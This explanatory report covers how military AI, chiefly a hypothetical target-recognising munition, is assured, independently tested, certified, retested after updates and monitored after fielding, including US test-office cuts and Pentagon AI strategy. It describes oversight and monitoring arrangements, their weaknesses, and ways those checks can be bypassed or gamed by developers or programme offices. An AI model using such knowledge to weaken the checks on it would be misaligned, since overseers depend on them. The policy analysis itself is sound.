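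The search for defeaters also has no clear stopping point, according to Diemert and colleagues' interviewees. A list of common types would make the search more systematic, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers seven broad categories. They come from only six safety arguments, so a team that covers all seven categories could still miss an important defeater.

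Independent review is the most common check. All 19 interviewees had used independent or peer review, but one thought their field relied on it too much. Five described a stricter version in which the reviewer checks whether the evidence supports each step of the argument. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, so involving an outsider is not enough if nobody seriously tries to prove the case wrong.

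### Why a single confidence figure can mislead

Officials might want a figure for confidence in the top claim, such as 90%. Several methods calculate one by giving each part of the case a number and combining the numbers. Suppose experts are 95% confident in each of the munition's seven sub-claims. If the doubts are independent, confidence that all seven are true is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. If all the doubts have one common cause, such as the lens, it could be as high as 95%. If no two sub-claims can be false at once, it is 65%. Someone has to judge how the doubts are related, and that judgement can change the result by 30 percentage points.

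How an author divides the case into sub-claims can also change the figure. If the author splits one sub-claim into two and the experts give each half 95%, the figure calculated by assuming independence falls from 70% to 66%, even though there is no new evidence about the weapon.

Of the 19 people Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of such methods and only one had a clearly positive one. Two had used them on a real system. Some distrusted the calculations or the numbers that experts put into them, and some feared that officials would trust a bad number more than no number. The methods also take a lot of work. One needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument and three for each item above, so a case with 500 items would need more than 1,500.

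Graydon and Holloway examined several of these methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Diemert and colleagues add that Graydon and Holloway had little success reproducing the published examples, or got implausible results.

A simpler method is to count how many defeaters the team has resolved. This gives officials a rough idea of progress, but it is easy to manipulate. A team that has resolved 23 of 25 serious doubts could add 75 trivial ones, answer them all and report 98 out of 100.

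Measured numbers, such as the wrong-flag rate and its margin of error, still belong in the case. For the argument as a whole, a short list of the weakest assumptions and unresolved doubts is probably more useful than a single figure. Officials who read that nobody has tested the munition against disguised buses can order more tests, restrict its use or refuse approval. A figure of 90% would not help them choose among these. Under the British directive, the armed forces must not adopt AI for a particular use if the uncertainty in the assurance process itself presents too much risk.

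## Independent testers and certification bodies

Officials who receive the munition's assurance case need someone who did not write it to check it. This examiner may work for the developer, the armed forces, the minister or an outside institute. The examiner's employer affects which faults the examiner can find and whether anyone has to act on them.

### Degrees of independence

| Examiner | Answers to | Main advantage | Main weakness |
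|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own testers | The company's managers | They know the system best | Their employer loses money if the weapon fails |
| A separate military test agency | The service's senior commanders | It has ranges, soldiers and clearances | The same service wants the weapon |
| An office reporting to the minister or legislature | The minister, and the legislature that funds it | It can criticise a service openly | A minister can cut its staff |
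| An outside company or institute | Whoever pays for the work | It has no stake in the military's plans | It sees only what others agree to show it |

More independent testers tend to know less about the system. A tester who works for a munition's developer may remember that all 2,000 snow scenes in the training data came from two villages, which an outside institute might take weeks to discover. But the developer could lose a contract if the tester reported it. A military test agency earns nothing from the sale, but its commanders may still want the munition to pass because they have already promised it to troops by spring.

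US law limits the developer's role in operational testing, the final tests of major weapons. The contractor's employees may take part only in roles the military plans to give them when the weapon is used in combat.

An examiner can be independent of the developer and still rely on the developer's evidence. Suppose the recogniser has a serious fault and each of two examiners has an 80% chance of finding it. If they work separately, there is a 4% chance that both miss it. If the second examiner reuses the first one's images and labels, that chance could be close to 20%, because the second would probably miss whatever the first missed.

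### What an examiner needs

An examiner can measure the recogniser's error rate just by giving it images and checking its outputs. The examiner needs access to the model itself to find out why it flags harvesters, and access to the training data to check that the model wasn't trained on the test images.

Much of this material is secret because an enemy would value knowing how well the munition resists jamming and which vehicles it fails to recognise. The examiner's staff, computers and offices therefore all need security clearance.

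Few people understand neural networks, warheads and the law of armed conflict equally well, so independent testing requires a team. A machine-learning specialist would notice near-copies in a test set, but might not know that some armies cover the red cross on their ambulances near the front. A military doctor could explain this practice and why software that recognises the emblem cannot be the only protection for ambulances.

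An independent test team needs a written standard, such as a limit of 0.1% on wrong flags over a full mission. Without one, the team can only offer an opinion, and a developer who dislikes it can seek another.

Finally, someone has to act on a bad result, and examiners differ in their power to make that happen. The weakest can only advise the programme office. Others can publish their findings or report them to the legislature, which makes the findings harder to ignore. The strongest can withhold a certificate that is required before anyone may use the weapon.

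### What a certificate covers

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system meets a stated standard. A certificate for the munition might contain:

- the recogniser's version and hash, with the models of camera and processor;
- the standard it meets, including the 0.1% limit;
- the operating envelope, such as open farmland in daylight without snow;
- the conditions of use, such as a working radio link at launch;
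- the name of the authority, the date and any open doubts.

An accurate certificate can still mislead a crew who see only the word "certified" on the crate and launch the munition at dusk over a town. The certificate does not cover that use or a retrained version of the model. The certifier also takes the 0.1% standard as given, so certification is not evidence that the standard is strict enough. The commander still has to judge whether a particular attack is lawful.

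A defence company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certificate covers the company's processes, such as whether it assesses risks and keeps records. It does not cover the performance of its weapons, so a certified company can still build a target-recognition system that confuses harvesters with tanks.

Accreditation is a further step, in which an official body checks that a laboratory or certifier is competent to do a certain kind of work. (Accrediting a simulation is a different process.) The accreditation covers only that work, so a laboratory accredited to test electrical safety has no special authority on target recognition.

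### Certification by task

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes certifying an autonomous system task by task, much as a pilot qualifies first to fly and later to fly at night or in cloud. For the munition, the record might look like this after a year of testing:

| Task | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Search inside the box | At most 1 crossing in 1,000 missions | Certified |
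| Break off on a stop order | At least 99 of 100 trials, with 3 seconds' notice | Certified |
| Point out armoured vehicles to an operator | At least 95% detected | Certified |
| Choose and attack a vehicle without approval | At most 0.1% wrong flags over a mission | Not certified |

The army could use this munition for reconnaissance, or with an operator who approves each attack, while testers continue to work on the fourth task. Commanders would get something useful sooner, and the certifier would be under less pressure to approve everything at once.

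Tasks can interfere with each other, however. A munition that passes the first two separately may still leave the box if a stop order makes it climb straight ahead near the edge. The certifier therefore also has to test combinations of tasks, and four tasks make six pairs.

The comparison with human licences also has limits. A British driving examiner watches a learner for about 40 minutes and then lets them drive on roads the examiner has never seen. This is reasonable because a person who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will almost certainly stop for one in a blue coat. Testers cannot assume the same of a machine-learning recognition system, so its certificate has to cover a narrower range of conditions and be based on many more trials.

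### Military airworthiness as a model

Military aviation has the closest thing to a working certification system. Before a new type of aircraft enters service, its engineers and an airworthiness authority agree which criteria apply, from the strength of the wings to the behaviour of the flight software. The engineers submit evidence for each criterion, and inspectors decide whether it is enough. The authority then certifies the design, restricts how crews may fly it, or refuses certification. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, after Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod accident. The authority is part of the ministry but separate from the units that fly the aircraft.

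For conventional flight software, inspectors can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test of that code. DO-178C, a civil aviation standard that military programmes often use, requires tests of the most critical software to exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome.

A learned recogniser could pass such a check almost immediately. Its code mostly multiplies and adds the model's internal numbers in the same order for every image, so testing it on a few images may run all of the code. The recogniser's behaviour depends on those numbers, of which there may be 20 million, and no inspector can identify which of them implement the requirement "do not flag harvesters". This helps explain why, as the head of the US Air Force Test Pilot School said after the X-62A flights, no authority could yet certify such software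 for flight-critical systems.

An airworthiness certificate would also cover only part of what the munition's owner has to show. Inspectors might well catch an autopilot that miscalculates the aircraft's weight, the fault that destroyed a YFQ-42A, but they would not check whether the munition dives on the right vehicle. A certifier of military AI could still copy airworthiness authorities by employing permanent engineering staff, agreeing criteria before testing and having the power to ground a fleet.

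### Arrangements in the United States, Britain, India and NATO

The US has an unusually independent military tester in the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 after failures that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. For major weapons, the office must approve the operational test plan and report on the results before full production. It can delay a weapon by rejecting an inadequate test plan, but it cannot stop the secretary from fielding a weapon that performed badly in testing.

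Britain's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, leaves more of the assurance to the parts of the armed forces that will use the system. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) report in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that the Ministry of Defence has appointed Responsible AI Senior Officers to help them work out their own methods. People who know the work can tailor the checks to it, but a senior officer whose own command is waiting for the system is less independent than the American test office. Some of Karner and colleagues' interviewees found the directive a useful starting point but wanted more detail.

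India's armed forces launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework in October 2024. It sets out criteria under five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Examiners can judge a weapon against these criteria, but the criteria alone don't give anyone the power to reject it.

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard in February 2023 and planned to finish it that year. The standard was meant to help companies and institutions check that their AI projects comply with international law and NATO's values. A shared standard could save allies from repeating each other's tests, though each ally would still decide for itself which weapons to approve.

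The EU's AI Act requires some high-risk systems to be assessed by a "notified body", an independent organisation that a member state has authorised. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, mainly because national security is the responsibility of member states. EU lawmakers also considered international law a more suitable framework for military AI. If the munition's developer sold the same recogniser to a civilian border agency, the Act would apply to that use, but approval for border work would be little evidence that the recogniser was fit for attacking tanks.

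No accredited third party is publicly known to certify AI-enabled weapons anywhere. A secret arrangement is possible, but evidence from Britain suggests otherwise. Karner and colleagues found that the country has no authoritative, independent organisation with the legitimacy to inspect and approve AI for defence and security. Outside companies test parts of such systems, but governments give the approval.

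### The British market for outside assurance

Karner and colleagues work at or with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and Imperial College London supported their study. They reviewed public documents and held 15 interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025. The sample is small, and some interviewees sell assurance, but the study gives a rare account of how that market works.

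Interviews showed large differences between organisations. Intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when there were few outside suppliers, so they built their own teams and now use external tools mainly for specialised tests. The armed forces have long experience of testing equipment in dangerous conditions, but officials described their AI assurance as "nascent" and "not mature". Several interviewees called outside help critical because the forces lack the staff and resources to do everything themselves.

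Officials also want outside testers because they distrust developers to assess their own systems. Police forces have already asked the National Physical Laboratory to test the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. Facial recognition is easier to hand over for testing than a munition because the laboratory doesn't need secret information about an enemy's tanks.

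Buyers cannot easily tell which suppliers are competent, because nobody certifies the companies that offer AI assurance and the term can mean anything from a narrow technical test to advice on paperwork. Suppliers complain that they often aren't given the training data or told how the system will be used, that contracts may end after a pilot project, and that a small company may not be able to afford a risky defence job. Many suppliers concentrate on the most advanced AI models, while the armed forces need help with a much wider range of systems.

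Purchasing rules slow the acquisition of AI models. One official told Karner and colleagues that if the ministry bought models the way it buys tanks, it would get one model a decade. Much of Britain's defence funding for autonomy will not arrive until 2027.

The study cites an outside estimate that AI assurance across all industries contributed £1.01 billion to the British economy in 2024, and a forecast of £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Assurance skills may become more common with that growth, but a company that audits bank software would still need clearances and weapons experts before it could examine the munition.

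### The cuts to the American test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by September, and GAO, which released an audit of the changes on 30 June 2026, still counted 45 in January. The land warfare team, which might oversee a munition like the hypothetical one, went from 19 posts to 4 and then up to 5.

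The office also oversees fewer weapons programmes. Its list held between 237 and 266 programmes in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in 2025. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed its attention. Even so, there are now about 3.8 programmes for each authorised post, up from 2.1.

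Staff who follow individual programmes told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, often outside their own fields, and that expertise in electronic warfare was scarce. That expertise matters for a munition that depends on radio signals for both its position fix and its stop order. Ending contractor support also cut staff off for about two months from a central store of test data managed by a non-profit research institute. The order also abolished the posts of the senior civilian deputies, whose standing, roughly that of a two-star general, helped them tell a service that its weapon did not work.

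GAO concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a weapon that had. This limits the evidence, although an office with fewer experts is also less likely to find such a case. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the reductions constrain the "depth and breadth" of oversight.

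The test office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. The signatories asked the Pentagon to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They also noted that the department had not yet acted on GAO's earlier recommendations about testing policy. Congress had ordered the office to report on how the reorganisation affected testing within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the office had not submitted the report by May.

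### The October 2026 audit of Pentagon AI

A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, examined how the Pentagon carries out its "Responsible AI" policy, which is meant to make AI safe and trustworthy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office oversees the policy, and the services and agencies implement it. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher.

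GAO asked ten parts of the department, including all the main services, about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the answers:

| Question about the selected use | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has your organisation set up an oversight body, or started to? | 9 of 10 had |
| Has it taken steps to set up oversight activities? | 7 of 10 had |
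| Has your office identified operational risks? | 6 had, 4 had not |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs? | 7 said yes, 3 did not know |
| Do any requirements match the Responsible AI principles? | 4 said none did |

The table suggests that setting up a committee is easier than writing requirements that a tester can use. If the munition's programme office had no requirement for wrong flags, even an excellent examiner would have no standard for judging them. The table cannot show how many AI weapons lack proper checks, because its ten cases are not a representative sample and include other kinds of AI as well as automatic target recognition.

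Some of the answers confirm how hard it is to get access. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force respondent complained of a lack of transparency about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models. A Marine Corps respondent said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where weapons work usually takes place.

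The central office is understaffed. By February 2026 it had filled 3 of its 10 authorised Responsible AI posts, and it did not expect to fill the rest during its reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete. The office does not examine every AI system itself. Spending 20 working days on each of the 378 uses would occupy about 34 people for a year.

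A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Staff from four parts of the department told GAO that cooperation would have helped with problems they had in the meantime. GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

The office used to report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose organisation promotes new technology. This could bring oversight closer to the engineers, but it puts one official in charge of both speeding up AI and checking it. A strategy issued in January 2026 also shifted the policy's emphasis. It calls for "AI first" armed forces and says that Responsible AI means using models without usage restrictions that might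 limit lawful military applications.

### The case for speed

Hegseth defended the broader change in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the Pentagon should accept more risk when buying weapons so that soldiers face less when fighting. His order on the test office targeted functions that the law did not require or that others duplicated, and it projected savings of $300 million a year. The services still have their own test agencies.

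An enemy can change its jamming in weeks, so a munition that spends a year in review may be out of date when it arrives. In the meantime, soldiers have to fight with older weapons, which can also kill civilians.

Whether it is worth delaying a new weapon for independent testing depends on how likely the weapon is to have a serious fault. Suppose testing takes four months, during which soldiers would launch 200 munitions. With the old weapon, 5% of launches hit a civilian vehicle, or 10 vehicles. If the new weapon performs as its developer promises, 1% do, or 2 vehicles. If it has a serious fault, 34% do, or 68 vehicles. Waiting therefore means 8 more civilian vehicles are hit if the new weapon works as promised, and 58 fewer if it has a serious fault. Testing first is better if the chance of a serious fault is above about 12%.

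The decision would change if crew protection or the outcome of a battle were at stake, and commanders might accept a higher chance of a fault if the old weapon also left their soldiers exposed. But they need an estimate of that chance, and independent testers are best placed to provide an unbiased one. Cutting duplicated paperwork could save time without losing this information, but the services would probably lose some of it if they cut the specialists who understand jamming without replacing them.

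The "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for buying weapons, lets programmes skip some of the usual steps. By February 2026, the test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route. The office's staff warned GAO that services could use such routes to avoid the operational and live-fire testing that the law requires. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly adding oversight of these routes to the office's duties.

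### The Senate bill on reviewing autonomous weapons

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would close this gap for autonomous weapons. It would make the test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against an enemy that adapts, whichever purchasing route a programme used and whether or not it was on the office's list. Reviewers would have to check a weapon before development and again before fielding, and approvals would expire after three years. The Pentagon would also have to report to Congress every year.

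In one respect, the bill as introduced would make the reviews less independent. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials from different parts of the department have to agree. The bill would give the decision to the under secretary for research and engineering, who now oversees the Pentagon's AI office. The under secretary would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff only before fielding.

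The bill would also let the secretary exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors, provided that a review found it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. This would give legislators a veto over some of the most autonomous weapons, but they would need technical advice to use it well.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the bill into its draft of the annual defence bill in June 2026, and added a central record of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds, while the Senate draft would give the office a large new duty. Under the House version, the Pentagon would update its directive and have more freedom over the details.

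The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A vote to bring the Senate version to the floor failed, and by mid-September negotiators were preparing to merge the two versions, according to POGO (2026), an American group that monitors government. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust limits on military AI, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

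The test office has also attracted support. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a December text of the defence bill, has sections on the office's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports and a store for test data. All three topics had appeared in GAO's audit or the lawmakers' letter. The bill was not yet law in early December, and reviews of autonomous weapons still depended on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

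### Secrecy, conflicts of interest and scarce skills

Secrecy makes outside certification harder but still possible, because governments already clear companies and research institutes to handle secret work. In Britain, the company QinetiQ runs tests at 16 Ministry of Defence sites under a long-term agreement. A certifier could also publish a short statement that the munition meets a named standard and keep the error rates for each vehicle in a secret annex. The public would have to trust the certifier, since nobody outside could check the annex.

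Security clearance requirements also reduce the number of possible examiners. Karner and colleagues heard that police forces tend to return to the same few vetted companies. A certifier that gets most of its income from one ministry may hesitate to fail a project the ministry favours. A certifier may also sell military technology itself, as QinetiQ does, and so have to assess a competitor or a customer.

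Letting developers choose and pay the certifier would make substandard weapons more likely to pass. Suppose three certifiers each have a 20% chance of passing a substandard munition, and their errors are independent. A developer who could try all three and show only the best result would get a certificate 49% of the time. A government can prevent this by choosing the certifier itself, paying from a separate budget and requiring every result to be recorded, including failures.

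A shortage of specialists may be the tightest limit on independent testing and certification. The same people could work for the developer, the test agency or the certifier, and developers can usually pay more. A new certification body could therefore weaken the military's own test agencies by hiring their staff. Karner and colleagues also report that accreditation bodies may not know enough about defence to judge whether a certifier is competent.

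One official described a compromise in which the government would set the criteria and thresholds, outside companies would test systems against them, and the government would then check the results with its own testers or another outside company. Scarce military experts would mainly write standards and repeat the most important tests. This only works if someone outside the programme office sets the thresholds, because even an honest certificate would be worthless if the standard were lenient.

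Outside certifiers could begin with the less secret parts of the munition. An accredited laboratory could run 299 trials of the stop order, or check the code that keeps the munition inside its assigned area, without seeing images of enemy tanks. How often the munition wrongly flags something as a target depends on secret images and on guesses about the enemy's next disguise, so cleared government testers are better placed to judge that for now. They would need enough staff and a director whom the service buying the munition cannot dismiss.

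## When updates and new conditions undo an approval

Officials approve one version of a weapon for one set of operating conditions. If engineers later change the weapon's software, or soldiers take it somewhere new, the tests behind the approval may no longer apply.

### What can end an approval

Five kinds of change matter most for the munition:

| Change | Example | What stops being reliable |
|---|---|---|
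| Retraining | The developer adds images and trains the recogniser again | All scores of the old recogniser |
| New sensor | A new camera gives sharper images with less contrast | Scores on images from the old camera |
| Compressed model | Engineers shrink the recogniser to fit a cheaper processor | Scores and response times of the full model |
| New theatre | The army moves the munition from farmland to desert | Test images and traffic estimates |
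| Changed enemy | Tank crews start covering their vehicles with hay | Detection rates |

A hash check would detect the retrained and compressed models, because each is a different file, but it would miss the new camera, the desert and the hay. The owner needs people to report those changes, including the mechanics who fit the cameras and the intelligence officers who watch the enemy.

Under US Directive 3000.09, a changed weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved (quoted in Kwik, 2025, *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*). This wording leaves room for judgement. A programme office in a hurry has a reason to call a change small, so someone outside the office should classify it.

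### Retesting the munition after a snow update

The munition is approved for snow-free open farmland in daylight. Before winter, the developer retrains the recogniser with 2,000 snow scenes and asks for approval to use the munition in snow. The request covers both a new version of the recogniser and a wider envelope, and testers should judge them separately.

The first step is to classify the change. The recogniser is new, but the camera, radio, flight code and warhead are the same. The proposed envelope adds snow and temperatures down to −15°C. Engineers mark every claim in the assurance case that depends on the recogniser or the weather.

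Next, testers rerun the old tests to check that the update has not broken anything that used to work, which engineers call regression testing. The old version made 4 wrong flags on 10,000 civilian images without snow, the most that the testers allow, and the new one makes 7. The testers compare the two versions and find that the update corrected two old mistakes and introduced five new ones, all five involving white vans on pale stubble. The developer changes the training and submits another version, which makes 3 wrong flags on a fresh set of 10,000 images and still detects more than 95% of armoured vehicles.

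Testers then add tests for the new conditions. In January the roads have snowploughs, some of them on tracks, instead of combine harvesters. If only 10 of 10,000 winter images of civilian vehicles show a snowplough, the recogniser could flag 4 of the 10 and still pass. Testers therefore need many more pictures of snowploughs and a separate result for them. They also need pictures of armoured ambulances with snow covering the red cross.

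Cold affects parts of the munition that the update did not touch. If the fin motors stiffen and a turn takes 5 seconds instead of 4, the distance the munition needs to turn back from the edge of the box, including the position error, rises from 141 m to 169 m. The code that keeps the munition inside the box is still correct, but engineers have to give it the new turning time. A cold battery may also run out before the 30 minutes are over.

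The testers and the programme office can now work out which of the earlier evidence still counts:

| Earlier evidence | Without snow | In snow |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons review and traffic estimates | Valid | Lawyers need winter traffic figures and ambulance results |
| Sandbox tests | Old scores no longer count | Testers need new images |
| Simulated missions | Simulation is reusable, but missions must run again | Simulated snow needs its own accreditation |
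| 360 live passes | Old results no longer count, but the video is reusable | Testers need new flights |
| Code analysis for the box and the stop order | Valid | Valid with the new turning time |
| Timing of operators | Valid | Testers should repeat it with winter gloves |
| Warhead tests | Valid | Testers should check the fuse in deep snow |

Testers can run the new recogniser on the old video to see what it flags. However, the video shows only the route that the munition flew with the old recogniser. If the new one had flagged a vehicle earlier, the munition would have turned towards it and filmed something else. Testers therefore still need some new flights without snow.

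The programme office amends the assurance case to record the new results, the evidence it has withdrawn and any new doubts. Officials then decide whether to approve the new version, and for which conditions. If the munition detects 96% of armoured vehicles with snow on the ground but only 88% while snow is falling, they could approve it for snow-covered ground and forbid launches during snowfall. They could also approve the new version only for the old envelope, or reject it and keep the old version.

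If a fault appears after approval, crews can roll back by reloading the previous version. This works only if the army has kept the old file and crews can tell which version each munition carries. If an army has updated 250 of its 400 munitions, it has two versions with different envelopes stored in identical crates. Rolling back also cannot undo changes in the enemy's behavior or the weather. If enemy tank crews have started using hay as camouflage, the old version may be no better at finding them.

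### Monitoring after fielding

The owner also has to notice changes that nobody announced. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, which covers operational testing, requires the programme manager to set criteria in advance for retesting the system after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan for noticing changes in the design or environment that may call for more tests, and must list what testers will measure again as sensors, data and threats change.

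The manual requires test organisations to enable timely detection of "data drift", a gradual shift in the distribution of the system's inputs. They must also support ways to control a fielded system, such as automatic alerts, automatic shutdown and a return to an earlier version or safer mode. The manual does not set a level of drift at which soldiers must stop using a weapon, so each programme has to choose its own.

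Section 5.3.6 of the Department of Defense autonomy guidebook describes what testing after acceptance could involve:

- continuous monitoring through logs, data sent back by radio and reports from users;
- regular tests in realistic scenarios, including difficult and unusual ones;
- red teams, which are specialists who try to make the fielded system fail.

The guidebook is advisory. It warns that this work takes staff and computing, can interrupt operations, and creates data that someone has to protect. The people who use a system can also change, so *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's Responsible AI toolkit, adds misuse and the loss of human skills to the list of things to monitor.

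For the munition, analysts could watch the recogniser's scores. In trials, perhaps 2% of vehicles scored close to the threshold for a flag. If 60 of 1,000 vehicles score that close in one week of combat, rather than the expected 20 or so, something has probably changed. This check is quick because nobody has to label the images. But it would miss a bus disguised with sheet metal if the recogniser gave it a confident score of 0.95, so analysts also need to look at a random sample of the video.

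Counting wrong attacks is more direct, but the evidence arrives late. If 5% of attacks normally hit a civilian vehicle, 20 attacks should hit about one. Four or more such hits would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time, which is a good reason to stop and investigate. By then, the munition would have hit about three more civilian vehicles than expected.

### The Asser Institute's proposal for repeated assessment

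In a paper published by the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, Kwik argues that militaries too readily accept AI failures as accidents of war, even when they could prevent the same failure from happening again.

In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, autonomous drones kill several civilians because a pattern on local clothing, seen from a particular angle, confuses the recogniser. Testers had checked typical local clothing, but not from that angle. The drones stay in use across several platoons for a month, and each commander may see only one mistake and take it for a fluke.

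People's knowledge changed during that month, or could have changed if they had compared reports, while the drones and the region stayed the same. Kwik calls this change in knowledge an "epistemic transformation". A rule that requires a new review only after a change to the drones or the region would not have covered it. The munition's owner should therefore reassess the weapon when new information emerges about an old fault, just as they would after fitting a new camera.

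In the first part of the proposal, iterative review, lawyers treat their approval as provisional. They keep collecting data after the weapon enters service and can add restrictions at once. For the drones, they might forbid use in regions where people wear such clothing. Kwik expects this review to take longer than a month, so in the second part, commanders track harm to civilians after each attack, share reports with neighbouring units and superiors, and change how they use the weapon.

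Kwik recommends broad precautions until engineers know the cause. A commander who knows only that the drones have hit local civilians could stop using them, check that no civilians are nearby before launching, or keep them for defence where no civilians are present. It would be unreasonable to assume that the clothing is to blame and launch whenever nobody is wearing it. Similarly, if three units report that the munition has dived on snowploughs, a ban on attacks near ploughs may be too narrow, because the munition could be reacting to any large vehicle that throws up snow.

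Kwik accepts that some first accidents may be unavoidable and that the method can only make repeats less likely. This is the hardest part of the proposal to defend, because soldiers would use a weapon knowing that its faults might first be discovered when it harms civilians. Kwik answers that many lawyers read Article 36 as requiring reviewers to judge a weapon by its normal expected use and what they can reasonably know at the time. The proposal also assumes that the owner has already done all the required testing, so it does not excuse skipping any.

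Kwik does not claim that existing law requires reviews to continue after a weapon is adopted, and admits that they would be expensive. They also depend on records that armies often lack. Kwik cites Hathaway and Khan, who found that American assessments after attacks were often incomplete and focused mostly on whether the attack had achieved its military aim. Such assessments are harder when a munition destroys its own log. Even so, sharing reports between units costs little compared with a new test campaign, and would probably have stopped the drones sooner.

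### The 30-day deadline for new models

US policy now requires much faster updates. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy that orders arrangements with AI companies so that the department can deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. The strategy makes this a "primary procurement criterion" for models. The office responsible for the deadline, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

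The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers" to rapid fielding. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. It could presumably waive parts of Manual 5000.101, but not the tests that Congress requires.

The 30-day deadline applies to models that companies release to the public, such as the language models behind chatbots, and would not cover the munition's recogniser. Manual 5000.101 leaves out generative AI, so it has no test procedures for the models with the shortest deadline.

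The strategy also gave seven leading projects, including swarms and AI agents for planning attacks, six months to hold their first demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department missed this deadline. They support removing many of the old barriers but think the department has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They note that the White House memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but did not name an office to do the work or direct money to it.

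### Operation Epic Fury

In early 2026, the US military used a commercial language model for targeting in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, through the Maven Smart System, and that it generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Kane and Chaudhry add that Maven has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day.

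The number of strikes comes from Pentagon data, the 1,000 targets from a Washington Post report, and the 5,000 from a book about the programme. All of these figures measure speed or volume, and none shows how many targets people rejected or how many were wrong. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but how long anyone had to check each target depends on how many people shared the work.

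Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Their warning was about the process and does not prove that AI caused a particular wrongful strike. The article also links to coverage of a deadly strike on an Iranian school, which had raised questions about AI targeting, but those questions do not establish that a model selected the school.

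The dispute over safeguards was about what the military may use a model for. Kane and Chaudhry say Anthropic tried to enforce limits on the use of Claude. The January strategy, which rejects such limits, ordered officials to add "any lawful use" wording to AI service contracts within 180 days. On 1 May, after the dispute, the department increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

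Limits on use and tests of accuracy are separate safeguards. A company could allow every lawful use of a model that nobody has tested for targeting, or forbid targeting with a model that does it well. But the larger number of suppliers adds to the testers' work. If each of the eight suppliers released a new model every three months, testers would have to assess 32 models a year, or one about every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department has not expanded its testing facilities or staff to match.

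### Faster testing

Delaying an update can lead to deaths, just as delaying a new weapon can. If an update to the munition reduced the share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles from 5% to 3%, and soldiers made 50 attacks a week, each week of retesting would result in one more civilian vehicle being hit on average. But skipping the tests could lead to far more deaths if the update had a serious fault.

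The Department of War argues more broadly in its strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It does not estimate either risk in the unclassified text, and the balance probably differs between a planning tool and a munition.

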